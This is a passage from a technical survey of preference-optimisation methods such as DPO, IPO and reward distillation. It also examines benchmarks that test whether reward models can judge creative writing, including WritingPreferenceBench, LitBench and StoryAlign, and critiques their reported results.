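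Xie and colleagues' remedy, NormBT, divides each pair's loss by the distance between the two responses' representations and multiplies it by a running average of that distance. They tested it with two base models of 2 and 3 billion parameters and two datasets of 80,000 pairs. Accuracy on the reasoning section of *RewardBench*, where many pairs differ only by a small mistake, rose by an average of 5.3 points. On hard chat, the section closest to nuanced judgement, the average change was almost exactly zero. Stronger updates on close pairs evidently help a reward model detect bugs in programs, but these results give little reason to think they help it recognise better writing.

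RLHF may still have an advantage, because an error in the reward model does not act on the policy directly. If the reward model gives two drafts the same score, the RLHF objective leaves their relative odds where the reference model had them. The preference is lost, but nothing else changes. DPO has no intermediate stage, so a misdirected update immediately changes what the policy writes. A reward model that wrongly favoured compliance would do more harm, because PPO would push the policy towards responses that comply.

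Xie and colleagues used their reward models to pick the best of up to 402 responses, not to train a policy. A larger reward model gave higher scores to the responses picked using the NormBT version. The obvious test would be to fit an explicit reward model to Razin and colleagues' refusal pairs, run PPO against it and see whether the refusal rate falls.

### When small differences teach the right thing

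Close pairs can also work well. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo revise answers by Llama 3 8B Instruct, changing as little as possible while improving clarity, correctness and engagement. The revision became the chosen response and the original the rejected one. For comparison, they had GPT-4 Turbo answer the same prompts from scratch, and they also built pairs using it only as a judge.

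The table shows the gain on two editions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. Each figure is for the best of 18 saved versions of the model. "Anchored loss" is a variant of DPO that separately raises the likelihood of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. Word overlap is the share of a pair's distinct tokens that appear in both responses.

| Chosen and rejected responses | Word overlap | DPO, June | DPO, August | Anchored loss, June | Anchored loss, August |
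|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo's revision over Llama's answer | 43% | +0.55 | +5.05 | +7.65 | +5.95 |
| Better over worse of two answers by Llama | 39% | +4.00 | +5.20 | +4.65 | +5.35 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's own answer over Llama's | 24% | −5.00 | −3.10 | −1.70 | −4.85 |
| Better over worse of two answers by other models | 18% | +1.10 | +4.30 | +0.80 | +4.65 |

The same strong model wrote the chosen responses in the first and third rows, but only the revisions helped. Two independent answers differ in many ways unrelated to quality, and DPO learns from all of them. In a light revision, most of the differences are improvements. This is the best argument for training on close pairs, and it would apply equally to an editor's corrections of a story.

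The evidence for changing the loss is weaker. On the revised pairs, the anchored loss beat DPO by 7.1 points in June but by only 0.9 in August. Selecting the best of 18 versions by their test scores also inflates every method's results. The benchmark measures knowledge and reasoning, not style.

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) directly tested a small difference in style, the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama 3.2 3B used about six per response on average, and they trained it on responses with only two or three.

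| Training | Average number of headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Fine-tuning on responses with 3 | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 against 3 | 6.1 |

DPO picked up a difference of a single heading, even though all the examples had fewer headings than the model already used, so it clearly doesn't overlook small stylistic preferences. But it learned only that more headings were better. The trained model turned nearly every word into a heading, and someone who prefers three headings to two does not want 81. Most judgements of style concern the right amount of something, such as humour or ornament, and pairs that always favour more of it can't show how much is too much. An explicit reward model trained on the same pairs might extrapolate in the same way, since they contain no evidence against more headings.

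Geng and colleagues use the term "delta learning" for learning from the difference between two responses, and they found that it also works for general quality. They ran DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after its initial fine-tuning, using answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as the chosen responses and answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as the rejected ones. The model's average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Tülu 3's original preference data, which came from much stronger models with GPT-4o as the judge, raised the average to 63.0. On AlpacaEval 2, the only preference benchmark among the 11, the score rose from 12.2 to 36.1 with the Qwen pairs and to 32.8 with the original data.

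The weak pairs worked because the difference between the two models was clear. Geng and colleagues paired Qwen models of seven sizes in all 21 combinations, always preferring the larger model's answer, and had GPT-4o grade the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average grade gap between chosen and rejected responses widened to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* likewise finds that once there is enough contrast, making the rejected responses worse helps little.

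*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) links success to the rejected response's probability under the reference model. It sampled eight candidates for each prompt and selected rejected responses that had a low probability under that model. This improved results for all five sources of responses it tried. It measured success on held-out problems, so the finding may not carry over to prose.

Two of Geng and colleagues' 21 datasets made their 8-billion-parameter model worse than it was before DPO. Both datasets took their chosen responses from the largest Qwen model, with 72 billion parameters, and their rejected responses from the 32- and 14-billion-parameter models. During training, the chosen and rejected responses both became less likely. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was teaching the model to avoid good answers, because both responses were much better than anything it could write.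 A dataset of nuanced judgements would also contain pairs of excellent responses that differ only slightly. The experiment can't show whether the small difference or the high quality made the model worse, because these pairs had both.

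## Preferences that are slight, or that people do not share

A preference can be slight even when two responses are nothing alike. Suppose 60% of readers prefer a spare opening to a story and 40% prefer a lush one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that split means a reward gap of ln 1.5, or about 0.41. At β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of writing the spare opening by

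$$e^{(\ln 1.5)/0.1} = 1.5^{10} \approx 58$$

If the reference model wrote both openings equally often, this policy writes the spare one 98% of the time. Its implicit reward still matches the 60/40 split, but readers could not tell from its stories that the vote was close. RLHF with accurate rewards would do the same, so only a larger β would make the policy's choices less lopsided.

Training can find that policy only if the labels reflect the split. A single label makes the preference look unanimous, so the DPO loss keeps falling however large the implicit gap becomes. It is 0.51 at the correct gap of 0.41, 0.05 at a gap of 3 and 0.002 at a gap of 6. A gap of 3 already multiplies the odds by e³⁰, about ten trillion. There was also a 40% chance that the one rater preferred the lush opening, which would move the odds just as far the other way.

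### The case for an imperfect reward model

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, trace the problem to the objective that RLHF and DPO both maximise. If Bradley–Terry holds, this objective is the average log-odds that a response beats another, minus the KL penalty. Log-odds have no upper limit, so raising a response's chance of winning from 99% to 99.33% adds as much to the objective as raising it from 50% to 60%. A certain win has infinite log-odds, which the KL penalty cannot outweigh at any value of β.

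People rarely all prefer the same response, but a small sample of raters often makes it look as if they do. If 80% of people prefer one response, three raters will all choose it about half the time.

RLHF shares this weakness in theory, but Azar and colleagues argue that it is more robust in practice because developers regularise the reward model and so don't fit it perfectly. Its scores therefore stay finite, and the KL penalty still has some effect. DPO skips the reward model and loses this accidental protection.

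The argument is plausible, but the benefit it describes comes from the explicit reward model being imprecise, not from it modelling readers' judgements better. The protection may also be weak. If the reward model's gap stops at 1, the odds still change by a factor of 22,000 when β is 0.1. Azar and colleagues cite common practice for this part of the argument and don't test it.

Their remedy, IPO, replaces the log-odds with the probability, so a response's reward is its average chance of beating another response. Because this reward lies between 0 and 1, the KL penalty always has some effect. The table shows how far each method's optimum shifts the odds between two responses at β = 0.1 when the dataset contains only those two.

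| Labels on the pair | DPO multiplies the odds by | IPO multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Many, split 60/40 | 58 | 2.7 |
| Many, split 80/20 | about 1 million | 20 |
| Many, unanimous | no limit | 148 |
| One | no limit | 148 |

IPO keeps the gap from growing without limit, but the last two rows are identical because, with one label per pair, its target gap is the same whether readers were nearly indifferent or all agreed.

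The fixed target has other drawbacks. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a model trained with IPO can reach zero loss and still favour the rejected response, if the reference model favoured it strongly enough. At β = 0.1, this happens when the reference model favoured it by more than 148 to 1. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO controls the ratio between the two responses' probabilities but not how far the policy moves from the reference model overall.

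Extra evidence for a ranking can make IPO separate the responses less. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, consider three responses where C beats B and B beats A. Adding a label that C beats A should increase confidence in that order, but it shrinks IPO's gap between C and A by a third, because IPO then has the same target gap for all three pairs.

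Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with three or four possible responses and no text. When the data ranked three responses in order, DPO learned to always choose the top one at every β they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference model when β was large.

### Early stopping and label smoothing

The gap would become infinite only if training never stopped. Developers do stop it, and Azar and colleagues accept that stopping early can limit overfitting. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li therefore analyse DPO, IPO and related losses after a finite number of steps, and describe how performance on new data declines as label noise rises.

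Fisch and colleagues object that no single stopping point suits every pair. If training stops early enough to protect pairs of similar responses, where the chosen response loses probability fastest, it underfits the more distinct pairs. Early stopping also doesn't measure how strongly people preferred one response to the other. The gap between the two responses when training stops depends partly on how easy the pair was to fit, and a slight preference for short sentences may be easier to fit than a strong preference for good jokes.

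Label smoothing treats every label as if it had a fixed chance ε of being wrong:

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\Delta) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

Here Δ is the gap between the implicit rewards. This loss is lowest when σ(Δ) = 1 − ε, so the gap is now finite. Setting ε to 0.4 gives the correct optimum for a 60/40 preference. With both ε and β at 0.1, the odds between the two responses change by a factor of 3.5 billion. Smoothing assumes that every preference is equally strong, so it can match the average strength while being wrong about almost every pair. Developers can apply the same formula to an explicit reward model, with the same limitation.

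Some methods try to work out which labels to trust. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that put noise in preference data at 20% to 40%, counting ambiguous preferences as well as mistakes. That definition is awkward for judgements of style, because when raters are split 60/40, 40% of labels go against the majority even if every rater reports their taste accurately. *RE-PO* criticises standard methods for treating all labels as equally reliable, and lists varying expertise and inconsistent instructions among the reasons they aren't.

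Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO*, add a separate noise term to each label and penalise its size with a constant λ. This effectively caps a pair's weight at λ, however badly the current reward misorders the pair. With λ at 0.3, a label that contradicts the rest of the data gets at most 0.3 of the maximum weight, whereas DPO would give it nearly the full weight. They prove that a version with an explicit reward model and a version of DPO lead to the same policy, so discounting doubtful labels doesn't require one. Either version could also discount a label that reflects an unusual taste rather than an error.

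### Putting graded scores back

If single labels hide how strong a preference is, one solution is to train on scores. Fisch and colleagues first fit an explicit reward model r to the preference pairs, then use it to score the responses already in the dataset. The policy learns to match the gaps between those scores:

$$\Big(r(y_1) - r(y_2) - \big[\hat{r}(y_1) - \hat{r}(y_2)\big]\Big)^2$$

Reward distillation uses a squared error to fit the gap in implicit reward between two responses to the gap in a reward model's scores. If the reward model scores the spare opening 0.41 higher, the loss is lowest when the implicit reward is also 0.41 higher, and a larger gap raises the loss. Training remains offline, and the reward model scores each response only once. Fisch and colleagues prove that, with accurate scores and data covering every response, the result is the policy that RLHF aims for. Reward-aware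 preference optimisation is a broader name for losses that fit the implicit gap to a gap in explicit scores. Some use the same squared error, and others compare the preference probabilities that the two gaps imply.

The reward model also learned from single labels, so it has to estimate the strength of a preference from other pairs. If spare openings won 60% of many similar comparisons, a model that can't memorise each one will learn a reward gap near 0.41. An implicit reward could average over similar pairs in the same way, and experiments would have to show whether it does so less well.

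Fisch and colleagues ran an experiment on Reddit summaries. They treated a reward model trained on human preferences as the ground truth and used it to relabel the data. They then built training sets of 30,000 pairs, varying how often the longer summary won from 20% to 80%, to test whether a misleading link between length and quality would distort the policy. The reward model tended to favour longer summaries, so the hardest sets were those in which the shorter summary usually won.

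Distillation beat both DPO and IPO on all the sets where the longer summary won half the time or less. In most of those sets, it did best with five reward models trained on subsets with different length biases, where the policy could match whichever model fitted it best on each batch. Distillation from a single reward model also did best when longer summaries won more than 60% of the time. A version of DPO with an extra KL penalty and no reward model didn't do as well, even though it also has a finite optimum, so the reward scores seem to do more than restrain the policy.

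On Anthropic's helpful dialogues, without any deliberate bias, the advantage disappeared. With Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, DPO and distillation from a single reward model each won 48.2% of the time. Distillation from five reward models beat DPO by 49.7% to 46.9%. This comparison is close to the ideal test of how much is lost without a reward model, because both methods train offline on existing responses and differ mainly in whether they learn from labels or scores. It suggests that the loss is small on ordinary data, although a general comparison of helpful answers could easily miss a difference confined to style.

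In *DPL*, Nath, Volozin and colleagues (2025) present Diverse Preference Learning, which uses graded scores without training a reward model. The scores, from 1 to 10, are those GPT-4 gave the responses in UltraFeedback. About 17% of the pairs are ties or nearly so, yet ordinary training still treats one response as better. The method sorts responses into good (7 or above), middling and poor (below 4), and uses these categories to weight three terms in the loss. The first makes the chosen response more likely, the second makes the rejected response less likely, and the third widens the gap between them. All three apply at full strength when a good response is paired with a poor one. When two responses are equally good, only the first applies, so the policy doesn't learn a distinction that the scores don't support.

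GPT-4o then picked the best of six models' answers to each prompt. The better version of the method won 21.3% of the time, compared with 17.1% for KTO, 13.3% for ORPO and 13.2% for SimPO. An even split would be 16.7%. Training on the tied pairs helped, since leaving them out lowered the method's win rates against the other methods by 0.4 to 3.4 points, as measured by a separate reward model.

These results don't settle whether graded scores recover nuance. Nath and colleagues did not compare their method with DPO or RLHF, and their main comparisons don't include the same three terms with constant weights, so the extra terms may explain much of the gain. GPT-4's scores also serve the role of an explicit reward model, although nobody trained one for the purpose. Each response has only one score, so the method captures the strength of GPT-4's preference but not how much readers disagreed.

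### What pooled labels measure

Pooled labels that split 50/50 between two responses don't distinguish readers who don't care which one they get from readers who are divided, with half strongly preferring each response.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but is missing from the data, such as who the rater was, what instructions they had or what mood they were in. They prove that a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to pooled labels ranks responses by their average chance of beating the others. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives candidates points for each rival they beat on each ballot. The proof assumes unlimited data, a fully flexible reward and comparisons drawn evenly from all pairs.

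The reason is visible in the loss. At its minimum, the derivative with respect to each response's reward is zero, which requires

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a, b)$$

where p(a, b) is the share of raters who prefer a to b. The left side is the number of wins the reward predicts for response a, and the right side is the number it actually gets, on average. A higher reward always means more predicted wins, so the ranking by reward has to match the ranking by average wins.

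Suppose raters compare three poems, one bold, one safe and one clumsy. Of these raters, 55% rank them bold, safe, clumsy. The other 45% dislike the bold poem and rank them safe, clumsy, bold.

| Poem | Against bold | Against safe | Against clumsy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Safe | 45% | | 100% | 72.5% |
| Clumsy | 45% | 0% | | 22.5% |

A majority likes the bold poem best, but the safe poem has the highest average and therefore the highest reward. The fitted reward predicts that 63% of raters prefer the safe poem to the bold one, but only 45% do. At β = 0.1, a policy that started equally likely to write either would write the safe one about 200 times as often. Without the clumsy poem in the data, the bold one would have the higher reward, and the policy would write it about 7 times as often as the safe one.

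So pooled training can rank a response that hardly anyone dislikes above the one most people like best, and the weak responses in the dataset affect the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters could exploit this. If the bold poem's admirers falsely claimed to prefer the clumsy poem to the safe one, the bold poem would rank first.

An explicit reward model does not avoid this problem, because DPO minimises the same loss and the condition above applies equally to its implicit reward. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that IPO's best policy depends directly on each response's average chance of winning a comparison.

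One of Azar and colleagues' toy results is hard to reconcile with this. They report that, from four responses, DPO chose one that beats a single rival 99% of the time and usually loses to the other two. IPO chose one that beats each rival 75% of the time. IPO's choice has a much higher average win rate, so DPO should have chosen it too if it had reached its optimum on evenly sampled comparisons.

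Comparison labels also don't record how much people care. In one of Siththaranjan and colleagues' examples, a chatbot helps students apply to college. Most users come from richer families and slightly prefer answers that leave out Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. Poorer students badly need that information, but each rater's label counts the same, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method, including DPO and RLHF, can always recover the average benefit to users from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

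### Modelling the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own method gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one. In the simpler version, the reward model outputs a mean μ and a spread s, and the chance that a beats b is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right)$$

where Φ converts the result into a probability, much as σ does. The bold poem could then have a wide spread, which explains why it beats a good poem 55% of the time and a bad one no more often. No single score can fit that pattern.

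They tested this on Anthropic's dialogues, where raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The reward models' training data did not include which criterion applied to each pair. The last two rows of the table show a second version of the reward model, which outputs a probability for each of several possible scores. The test used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

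| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, using the average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, using the lowest 1% | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Judging each answer by the bottom of its range of scores more than halved the failures without reducing accuracy on helpfulness. Pooled labels were enough to train a model to identify some answers as divisive. Standard DPO cannot represent such a range, because its implicit reward is one number per response. But these figures measure how reward models rank answers, not what a policy trained on them would write. The cautious rule would also be poorly suited to judging originality, since it would penalise a bold poem that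 divided readers.

If developers know which group each rater belongs to, they can add the group as an input to an explicit reward model, so that the same poem can score highly for one group and poorly for another. They can then train one policy per group, or a single policy on a combination of the scores, such as the lowest score from any group.

DPO can also account for a rater's group by including the group in the policy's prompt. The derivation still holds, because the normalising term now depends on both the prompt and the group, and it cancels when the same rater compares both responses. To serve everyone with one policy, developers can give more weight to the group whose preferences it currently fits worst. An explicit reward model makes it easier to change the balance between groups later, because developers can recombine the groups' scores without collecting more preferences or refitting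 the reward model to them, although they still have to retrain the policy.

When nobody has recorded which group each rater belongs to, training can alternate between estimating each rater's group and refitting a reward for each group. This works with explicit or implicit rewards, but it requires several labels from each rater and a record of who gave them. If a dataset pools single labels anonymously, a rater's unusual taste can't be distinguished from a mistaken click.

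## Whether explicit reward models recognise good writing

The case for using an explicit reward model on open-ended tasks depends on the model being able to tell good writing from merely competent writing. If it can't, training a policy against it won't preserve the distinctions that critics say DPO loses. Two benchmarks from 2025 test this ability, and their results seem to conflict. Standard reward models did little better than guessing on one but agreed with readers 78% of the time on the other.

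### WritingPreferenceBench

The pessimistic result comes from WritingPreferenceBench, the dataset that *Beyond Correctness* introduced. It has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese response pairs in 51 categories, including poems, fantasy stories, speeches, product reviews and meeting minutes. One prompt asks for a poem about a grandmother's broken refrigerator, now used as a cupboard, that guards the family's memories. Eleven annotators, each with eight hours of training, scored the responses.

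Requiring two of three annotators to prefer the same response filters out fewer pairs than it might seem, because at least two must agree whenever none of them scores the responses equally. The required gap of one point filters out more. In the English pairs, the chosen responses averaged 2.9 and the rejected ones 1.6, on a scale from 0 to 3 where 3 means publishable. These differences are matters of taste, but they aren't slight, so a reward model that can judge style at all should do well.

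The researchers tested seven released reward models. Four are sequence classifiers, the standard kind that outputs only a score. The other three, from the RM-R1 family, are generative models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The table shows ranking accuracy in per cent.

| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Sequence classifier | 46.8 | 53.5 |
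| RM-Mistral-7B | Sequence classifier | 62.6 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Sequence classifier | 53.1 | 52.0 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Sequence classifier | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative | 81.8 | 73.3 |

The classifiers averaged 52.7% across the two languages. Fourteen general-purpose language models, with no special training as judges, averaged 53.9%. *Beyond Correctness* contrasts these figures with 81.8% for generative reward models and suggests that judging subjective quality may require explicit reasoning.

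But 81.8% is one model's score in one language. The three generative models average about 67% in English and 62% in Chinese. The two with 7 billion parameters differ by 25 points in English, which is more than the gap between the averages for generative models and classifiers. RM-Mistral-7B, a classifier, beat one generative model in English and matched another.

The classifiers' average has problems too. AceMath is a reward model for mathematics, so its failure to judge poems is weak evidence about reward models in general. Seven of its eight English genre scores are also identical to those of Skywork-Gemma, an unrelated model nearly four times its size, and the eighth differs by one point, so one of the two rows is probably an error. The other two classifiers average about 58% in English, and RM-Mistral's 62.6% is far too high to be chance on 1,200 pairs. Standard classifiers therefore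 seem able to do this task, but only weakly.

*Beyond Correctness* also reports that accuracy ranges from 18.2% to 81.8% between genres, and cites this as evidence that reward models rely on brittle rules of thumb. Both scores occur on the Chinese poems. Nearly all the scores in that genre are multiples of one eleventh, which implies that it has only 11 pairs, and that one classifier got 2 right and another got 9. Guessing by coin toss would give from 2 to 9 correct answers about 99% of the time.

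The results on English scripts are harder to dismiss, although that genre seems to have only 23 pairs. Thirteen of the fourteen general-purpose judges scored below 50%, whereas random errors should have left about half of them above it. The judges may favour a kind of dialogue that the annotators didn't, or the labels on those few pairs may be unusual.

Length may also affect the scores. *Beyond Correctness* describes its pairs as matched for length, but the chosen English responses average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. Some very long responses account for much of this gap, since the medians are 962 and 792. A judge that favoured longer texts might still beat chance, so the scores would be easier to interpret alongside a baseline that always picks the longer response.

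### Newer judges on the same pairs

Newer language models have done only a little better. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents LongJudgeBench, a test of how well models judge long documents. Its creative-writing part is a sample of 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench, so it isn't independent evidence. The judges included GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6, but not the strongest models available by late 2026. The judges averaged 57.8%, and the best, Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode on, reached 63.9%. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of up to 6 points.

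Giving the judges a written rubric barely changed their average accuracy, which was 57.7% without one and 57.8% with one. Rubrics helped much more with research reports, where accuracy on one dataset rose from 55% to 71%. A judge can use a rubric to check whether a report covers its subject, but an instruction to reward originality doesn't explain how to recognise it.

Chen and colleagues showed each pair of responses in both orders. Swapping the order changed GPT-4o-mini's choice of the better response in 79% of pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's in 62% and Kimi-K2.6's in 11%. If a judge picks the first response both times, it is right exactly once, so each such pair pulls its score towards 50%.

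A near-chance average can therefore hide some ability. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 58.4% overall, but it was right about 72% of the time on pairs where its verdict stayed the same after the order was swapped. Kimi-K2.6's verdicts rarely changed with the order, but the stable ones were right only about 57% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash seems to recognise some differences in quality and to choose by position otherwise. Kimi-K2.6's preferences are more consistent but often differ from the annotators'. Developers who use a model to label preference pairs could discard the labels that change with the order, which would improve the labels from a judge like DeepSeek-V4-Flash much more than those from one like Kimi-K2.6.

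### LitBench

Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) report the optimistic result in *LitBench*. They paired stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to a prompt and readers vote on them, and treated the story with more upvotes in each pair as the chosen response.

Raw vote counts are a poor measure of quality, so the researchers filtered the pairs. Both stories needed at least 10 upvotes, and the counts had to differ by at least 25%. The winner also had to be the later post, so that it couldn't have won just by being visible for longer. The longer story still won in 65% of the remaining pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs from later.

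The table shows how often different judges agreed with the votes on the test pairs.

| Judge | Trained on LitBench? | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry classifier (Llama, 8B) | Yes | 78% |
| Generative, gives only a verdict | Yes | 78% |
| Generative, reasons first | Yes | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 58% |

Training raised a modest-sized model from 58% to 78%, above every untrained judge. The classifier has the same design as those that did badly on WritingPreferenceBench, so a single score can evidently capture a good deal about which stories readers like.

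Filtering the data also mattered. Fein and colleagues trained small classifiers on two looser versions of the data, with 395,000 and 1.03 million pairs. Neither classifier exceeded 70% accuracy, and both did worse than one trained on the much smaller filtered set. Without the length filter, the classifier learned to prefer longer stories.

### Why the two tests disagree

Training probably explains part of why reward models did better on LitBench than on WritingPreferenceBench, but not all of it. The LitBench classifier learned from tens of thousands of stories from the same forum as the test, while the reward models tested on WritingPreferenceBench were built for other purposes. But two models used as judges without training for the task also did better on LitBench. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71% on LitBench and 49% on the English half of WritingPreferenceBench, and OpenAI's o4-mini scored 70% and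 57%. For LitBench, Fein and colleagues chose their judges' instructions by trying several versions on sample pairs, which may have helped a little, but preferences between LitBench's pairs must also be easier to predict.

One reason may be that the labels record different tastes. An upvote count pools the reactions of many readers in one community, which averages out individual quirks. When Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs, they found that the winners often had an unexpected twist, a clever punchline or surprising humour, and that the losers felt dry or were hard to follow. The annotators for WritingPreferenceBench instead judged whether a text was good enough to publish.

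Trained and untrained readers can prefer very different writing. In one experiment in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), expert writers preferred human prose to AI prose 82.7% of the time, while lay readers chose the human version 44.0% of the time. The lay readers praised writing that "flows well" or was easy to follow. One complained about the unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist known for them. A reward model trained on upvotes could match its labels very well and still be unsuitable for a literary magazine, though it might be exactly right for an app that writes bedtime stories.

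Expert labels also lower the maximum accuracy a reward model can reach, because experts disagree with each other. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which GPT-4 and two other models rated stories on tests of creativity. Their ratings had almost no correlation with the experts' ratings. But the experts' agreement with each other was only 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it was as low as 0.27 on some tests.

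LitBench compares stories by amateur writers, who vary widely in skill and style, while WritingPreferenceBench compares texts by 20 language models, with faulty texts removed. WritingPreferenceBench is closer to RLHF, where a reward model has to compare several attempts by the same model.

Fein and colleagues' follow-up suggests that the difference matters. They had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used their Llama classifier to pick the best and worst of each 64. Crowd workers preferred the top pick 57% of the time and the bottom pick 41%. Stories at opposite ends of a ranking of 64 should differ more than two chosen at random, so this is a modest result for a classifier that had scored 78% on human stories. It still did better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did no better than chance. But the crowd workers weren't Reddit voters, so the drop could come from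 the change of readers as well as the change of stories.

### Does the type of reward model matter?

RM-R1-14B, from the generative family that did best on WritingPreferenceBench, scored below an older classifier, UltraRM-13B, on two other sets of writing comparisons, though only slightly on the second. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that RM-R1-14B scored 65.1% on LitBench and 58.9% on WQ-Arena, while UltraRM-13B scored 69.8% and 59.1%. The models differ in their training data, so the comparison doesn't show that classifiers are better. It does suggest that the 81.8% result reflects one particular model and dataset more than a general advantage of generative reward models.

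Classifiers got their worst results, and one of their best, on a benchmark made only of stories. In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models could pick the best of four stories, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. Eight released reward models scored between 14.9% and 49.7%, and four of them did worse than guessing. GPT-4o, used as a judge without further training, scored 66.3%. The released models tended to do better when the stories differed in fluency, and they favoured stories by language models over stories by people.

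Xia and colleagues then trained their own reward models on about 100,000 pairs of stories. Like the classifiers, these models gave each story a single score. The version built on Qwen3-8B chose correctly 75.0% of the time, which was better than GPT-4o and 25 points above the best released reward model. Classifiers seem to fail on stories mainly because their developers trained them on other data. The base model also matters, since a Llama model of the same size trained on the same pairs reached only 61.4%.

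These figures may somewhat overstate how well reward models recognise good writing. Four language models produced most of the initial rankings by scoring stories written by other models. People then checked the rankings, but they may have been reluctant to overturn a reasonable choice. Language models also labelled about half of the training pairs, so some of the 75.0% may reflect taste that the models share.

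Single verdicts can also hide what a reward model misses. *From Coarse to Fine* (2026) criticises existing benchmarks for relying on them, and tests whether writing reward models can rank several candidates by how well they meet specific requirements. This would help distinguish a model that recognises a formal tone from one that recognises original imagery, but it still measures instruction-following more than taste because the requirements are stated.

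### When reasoning helps

Evidence on whether reasoning helps models judge writing appears contradictory. The best model on WritingPreferenceBench reasons before it decides, but so does OpenAI's o3, which scored 48.1% in English. Doubao 1.5 Pro, which has no special reasoning mode, scored 68.7%. On LitBench, reasoning lowered a trained judge's accuracy from 78% to 72%.

How a judge learns to reason may explain part of this. Fein and colleagues trained their reasoning judge to imitate explanations written by GPT-4.1. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared several ways of training a 4-billion-parameter model on pairs of Reddit stories. The model chose correctly 60.0% of the time before training, 64.7% after imitating a larger model's reasoning, and 83.2% after reinforcement learning that rewarded any reasoning ending in the right verdict. Reasoning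 judges trained this last way beat judges that gave only a verdict at all five model sizes tested.

The correct answers in this experiment came from a 32-billion-parameter model, which matched Reddit's votes 79% of the time. The 83.2% therefore measures agreement with that model's judgements, and agreement with readers could be lower. Greater accuracy on fixed pairs also didn't lead to better training results. When Raychev and colleagues used the judges to train policies, the judges that gave only a verdict usually produced the policy whose writing was rated higher.

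*UniCreative* (2026) reports another good result for reasoning. Its reward model writes criteria suited to the request, then compares two texts against them. It scores 80.7% on LitBench, compared with about 78% for the best classifiers. The lead is small, since each figure has a margin of error of about 1.6 points with 2,480 test pairs.

### Learning from the reasons people give

A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, because with only two options, bad reasoning leads to the right one half the time. Training that rewards correct verdicts then reinforces the bad reasoning. Li and colleagues address this by using critiques people wrote to explain their preferences. They had 12,000 pairs with critiques and 48,000 with labels alone, including some from LitBench.

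A second model learns from the critiques to list the points that a good comparison of two responses should cover. It then checks the judge's written comparison against that list. The judge receives a basic reward for a correct verdict and a bonus for covering the listed points. If all the judge's attempts at a pair fail, it can revise one using the missing points as a guide, but it isn't told the correct verdict.

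The table shows accuracy in per cent for two judges trained on the same pairs, with and without the critiques.

| Judge | LitBench, labels only | LitBench, with critiques | WQ-Arena, labels only | WQ-Arena, with critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.3 | 65.7 | 56.1 | 61.2 |
| Gemma3-12B | 66.7 | 69.6 | 61.9 | 65.2 |

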